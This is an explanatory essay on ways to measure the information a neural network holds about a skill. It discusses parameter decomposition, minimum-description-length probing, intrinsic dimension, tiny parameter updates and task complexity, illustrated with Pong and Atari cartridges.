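Neither method shows what the chosen numbers do. Since 2025, researchers have tried to divide a network's weights by function. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed defining a network's mechanisms as the parts that give the shortest description of its behaviour on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept these aims but changed the way of finding the parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

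They split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each term, called a subcomponent, detects one direction $V_c$ in the incoming activations and writes along one direction $U_c$. In a game-playing network, a subcomponent might detect "ball rising" and add to the score for "up". Training optimizes the terms to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any given input.

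The method tests whether the other terms are unnecessary by removing them, wholly or partly, in the combination that most damages the output. The 2025 version removed random combinations, which could easily miss the one that mattered. The stricter test is useful because removing one part at a time can miss a backup that takes over the removed part's function.

Bushnaq and colleagues could interpret the roles of many of the subcomponents. Those in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so counting heads could give the wrong number of parts. The researchers also edited subcomponents by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which is better evidence that the subcomponents affect its predictions than a plausible label would be.

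For a game, we would need to count both the parts the network uses in a single frame and the parts it uses at any point in the game. For example, if ordinary flight and a bounce each used 50 parts and shared 40 of them, a single frame would use 50 parts and the game would use 60. Such counts are unlikely soon for a large vision-language model, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL is about 120 times as large as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

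### Counting in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for how difficult it is to extract a variable, such as the ball's direction, with a probe. Suppose two people both have a network's activations for 1,000 clips, but only one of them knows which of eight directions the ball moved in for each clip. The measure is the number of bits that person must send so that the other knows every label.

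The uniform code ignores the activations and uses log₂ 8 = 3 bits for each of the 1,000 labels, or 3,000 bits in total. A probe can shorten the message by giving the correct labels high probability, since a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, and sending its weights would take bits too.

The online code avoids sending the weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels by the uniform code, and both people train the same probe on it. They use that probe to code the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

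$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1})$$

K is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the number sent by the end of block i, S is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. In the ball example, the costs might be:

| Labels | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 3 | 300 |
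| Next 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Next 300 | 0.7 | 210 |
| Last 500 | 0.48 | 240 |
| All 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 |

The probe has compressed the labels by a factor of 3,000/900, or about 3.3. If it could code all 1,000 labels in 400 bits after training on them, the other 500 bits come from having to learn the probe. A probe on another layer might reach the same final accuracy but need many more examples, which would make its code longer.

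Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's test, in which a probe learns either real parts of speech or a random label for each word. On the input layer of ELMo, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones only 173,000. This number of bits, called the code length, therefore revealed memorisation that could not be seen from accuracy. Code length also gave the right answer for this layer with all ten probe designs they tried, while accuracy was misleading with eight.

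A short code means that direction is easy to learn from the activations, not that the part of the network that computes direction is small. A probe on the raw pixels is still needed for comparison.

### How does a network compare with a game cartridge?

Early Atari 2600 cartridges held 2 or 4 kilobytes of program. At 32 bits per weight, the Pong network of Li and colleagues takes up about 4 megabytes, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times as much. But someone could rebuild all its weights from the 6,000 numbers in z and the two random seeds that generate θ₀ and P. Those 6,000 numbers take up 24 kilobytes, about six to twelve times as much as a cartridge held.

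The cartridge and the network do different jobs, so we can't conclude that a network needs at least six times as much information to learn Pong as a programmer needs to write it. The cartridge moves the ball, runs the opponent, keeps score and controls the picture. The network finds the ball in the picture and chooses a move, and it may be unable to predict a bounce.

Playing a game well can also take much less information than stating its rules, or much more. If a program is given the ball's coordinates, it needs only one line of code to keep the bat level with the ball. The rules of chess fit on a page, but instructions for playing it well don't. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which six neurons chose the moves in Atari games. A separate component first compressed the screen image, and the count of six doesn't include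 it.

Both sizes also leave out things that the cartridge and the network rely on. The Atari's video chip handles moving shapes and detects when they overlap, so the cartridge doesn't need code for either. The network relies on its architecture and on the software that runs it. The 24 kilobytes is only an upper limit, because the numbers may not need 32 bits each and a better method might need fewer of them. The comparison shows that a million weights need not contain a million weights' worth of information about Pong, but it doesn't show whether the network has learned the cartridge's rules.

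### What changes the answer

All of these sizes except the probe's code length depend on a chosen standard of performance. Li and colleagues measured rewards from the worst possible result upwards. If their best Pong network won every game 21–0, a network that won by about 17 points would pass the 90% threshold. When they required a score as good as the original network's, the intrinsic dimension could rise almost to the full number of weights. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes by a Generalized Notion of Co-dimension* that any useful version of this measure must allow some tolerance. If all the perfect solutions lie within a limited region of weight space, the exact intrinsic dimension equals the total number of weights, however simple the task.

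A small increase in the target score can greatly increase the number of bits needed to reach it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that brings a language model up to a chosen score. The program could use the model's existing weights without counting them towards its length, and it could contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small weight update. For Olmo3-32B, 4,358 bits were enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, around 275 times as many. Both figures are upper limits, because no general procedure can find the shortest program.

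A probe's code length needs no pass mark because it is the total number of bits needed to encode all the labels. That total depends on the number of labels, so comparisons between layers should use the same clips. When researchers count dimensions of activity, the pass mark is the point at which they stop looking for more directions.

The starting network matters at least as much. Li and colleagues found that a convolutional network needed 290 adjustable numbers to recognise digits, while a fully connected one needed 750. When they scrambled the pixels in the same way in every image, the convolutional network needed 1,400 and the fully connected one still needed 750. The convolutional network had needed only 290 on the original images because convolution has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a smaller Olmo3 with random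 weights never got above 1.1% on GSM8K with any program they tried. After its initial training on text, it could reach 67.6% with a program of about 5 million bits. After further training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, although this training had included GSM8K's own training problems.

Redundancy increases some measures of size but barely affects others. Twenty copies of the ball's direction can take up twenty times as many dimensions of activity as one, but they hardly lengthen a description in bits, since "repeat this twenty times" is short. Intrinsic dimension also seems to depend little on spare capacity. Across 20 fully connected networks that differed by a factor of 24 in their number of weights, it varied by a factor of only 1.33. Grafts and decompositions are used to find the smallest part of the network that is enough for the skill, so they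 may leave out spare copies and are a poor guide to what must be deleted to remove it.

Tasks that share parts also need fewer adjustable numbers together than the sum of what each needs alone. Li and colleagues divided a pole-balancing game into keeping the cart near the centre, which needed 7 numbers, and keeping the pole upright, which needed 23. The full game needed 25, not the 30 that the two parts sum to. The scores were noisy, so a difference of five is only suggestive, but the effect was much larger in another test. Memorising random labels took 18 numbers per label for 5,000 images and 3.8 per label for 50,000, presumably because the network reused some of the same parts for many labels.

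When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one network on several tasks, the grafts for different tasks barely overlapped, though similar tasks overlapped more. A graft contains only what fine-tuning added, so the small overlap doesn't show that the skills are separate. When the researchers set the weights outside the mask to zero, instead of their values from before fine-tuning, the skill disappeared, even with masks that kept 90% of the weights. The tasks therefore relied on much of the network outside the grafts. In a network that plays games, the same parts might detect edges in Pong, Breakout and photographs, so their size can't be attributed to Pong alone.

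### A small change can switch on a large skill

Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, and it then solved about 91% of GSM8K problems. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. Their method changes each weight matrix W as follows:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right)V^\top$$

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and capture its strongest directions, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, by trial and error, and many weight matrices share them. The update can therefore do little more than recombine what the model already contains.

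The gain on GSM8K is uncertain, because the paper reports the untrained model's score as 76% in its text and 88.2% in its results table. Averages over six sets of mathematics problems are more informative. The untrained model scored 40.3%, the version with 13 trained numbers scored 50.1%, and a version with all its weights trained scored 55.2%. Training 13 numbers thus produced about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights, although the 40.3% and 55.2% figures come from another study.

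A 26-byte update is too small to hold English, arithmetic and a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Differences between models fit this explanation. Larger models needed smaller updates, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in their earlier training.

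The Atari had a switch for choosing among the games on a cartridge. Choosing one of 50 games takes less than six bits, but storing the game takes far more. Jiang and colleagues may have seen something similar when a small model got much further in a platform game after learning to specify how long to hold a key. Even if a few bytes were enough to teach that habit, they would not contain the model's ability to see platforms or judge a jump.

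Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the distinction exact. If C(T) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the chosen score on task T without the model, and C(T | θ) is the length with the model's weights θ available, then the information about the task in the model is

$$I(T;\theta) = C(T) - C(T \mid \theta)$$

A tiny update shows only that C(T | θ) is small. The skill could be large, because C(T) could be large. The researchers had no good way to estimate C(T), so they could not calculate the difference between the two.

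A small update can still rule out the possibility that training memorized the answers. An update of 26 bytes, or 208 bits, is far too small to store separate answers to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of update to calculate limits on how much worse a model can perform on new problems than in training. For a game, an update too small to hold a list of winning moves would be good evidence that training had not simply stored that list, though the original weights might already contain it.

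### Choosing a measure for an unseen game

The best measure depends on what one wants to know about the model and the game:

| Question | Measure | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has play made the new rule easier to read from a layer? | Code length of a probe | The same layer before play and after scrambled play |
| How much of a layer must an experimenter change to alter the move? | Dimensions of activity | Random directions, with the model's move as the outcome |
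| Is one version of a game harder for a network to learn from scratch? | Intrinsic dimension | The same network and pass mark for both versions |
| What did training on other games add? | Size of a graft or of the smallest update | Scores on games outside the training set |
| Does the network use the same parts for a bounce and for free flight? | Functional components | Removal of those parts in both situations |
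| How much was the model missing before it played? | Bits in the shortest note that brings it up to a set score | A note of the same length about another game |

In the experiment on bouncing and passing balls, the two rules are equally likely, so the uniform code uses 500 bits to record which rule applies in each of 500 games. A probe applied before play should not reduce that number. If the probe reduces it to 150 bits after real play but leaves it at about 500 after scrambled play, the model has made the rule easy to read. Patching would still be needed to show that the model uses the rule.

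The test in the last row of the table needs no access to the network's activations. Witness came close to running it when it gave models the true rules of its puzzles. That short text supplied most of what Claude Opus 5 had been missing but barely helped a smaller open model, which probably lacked much more than the rules.
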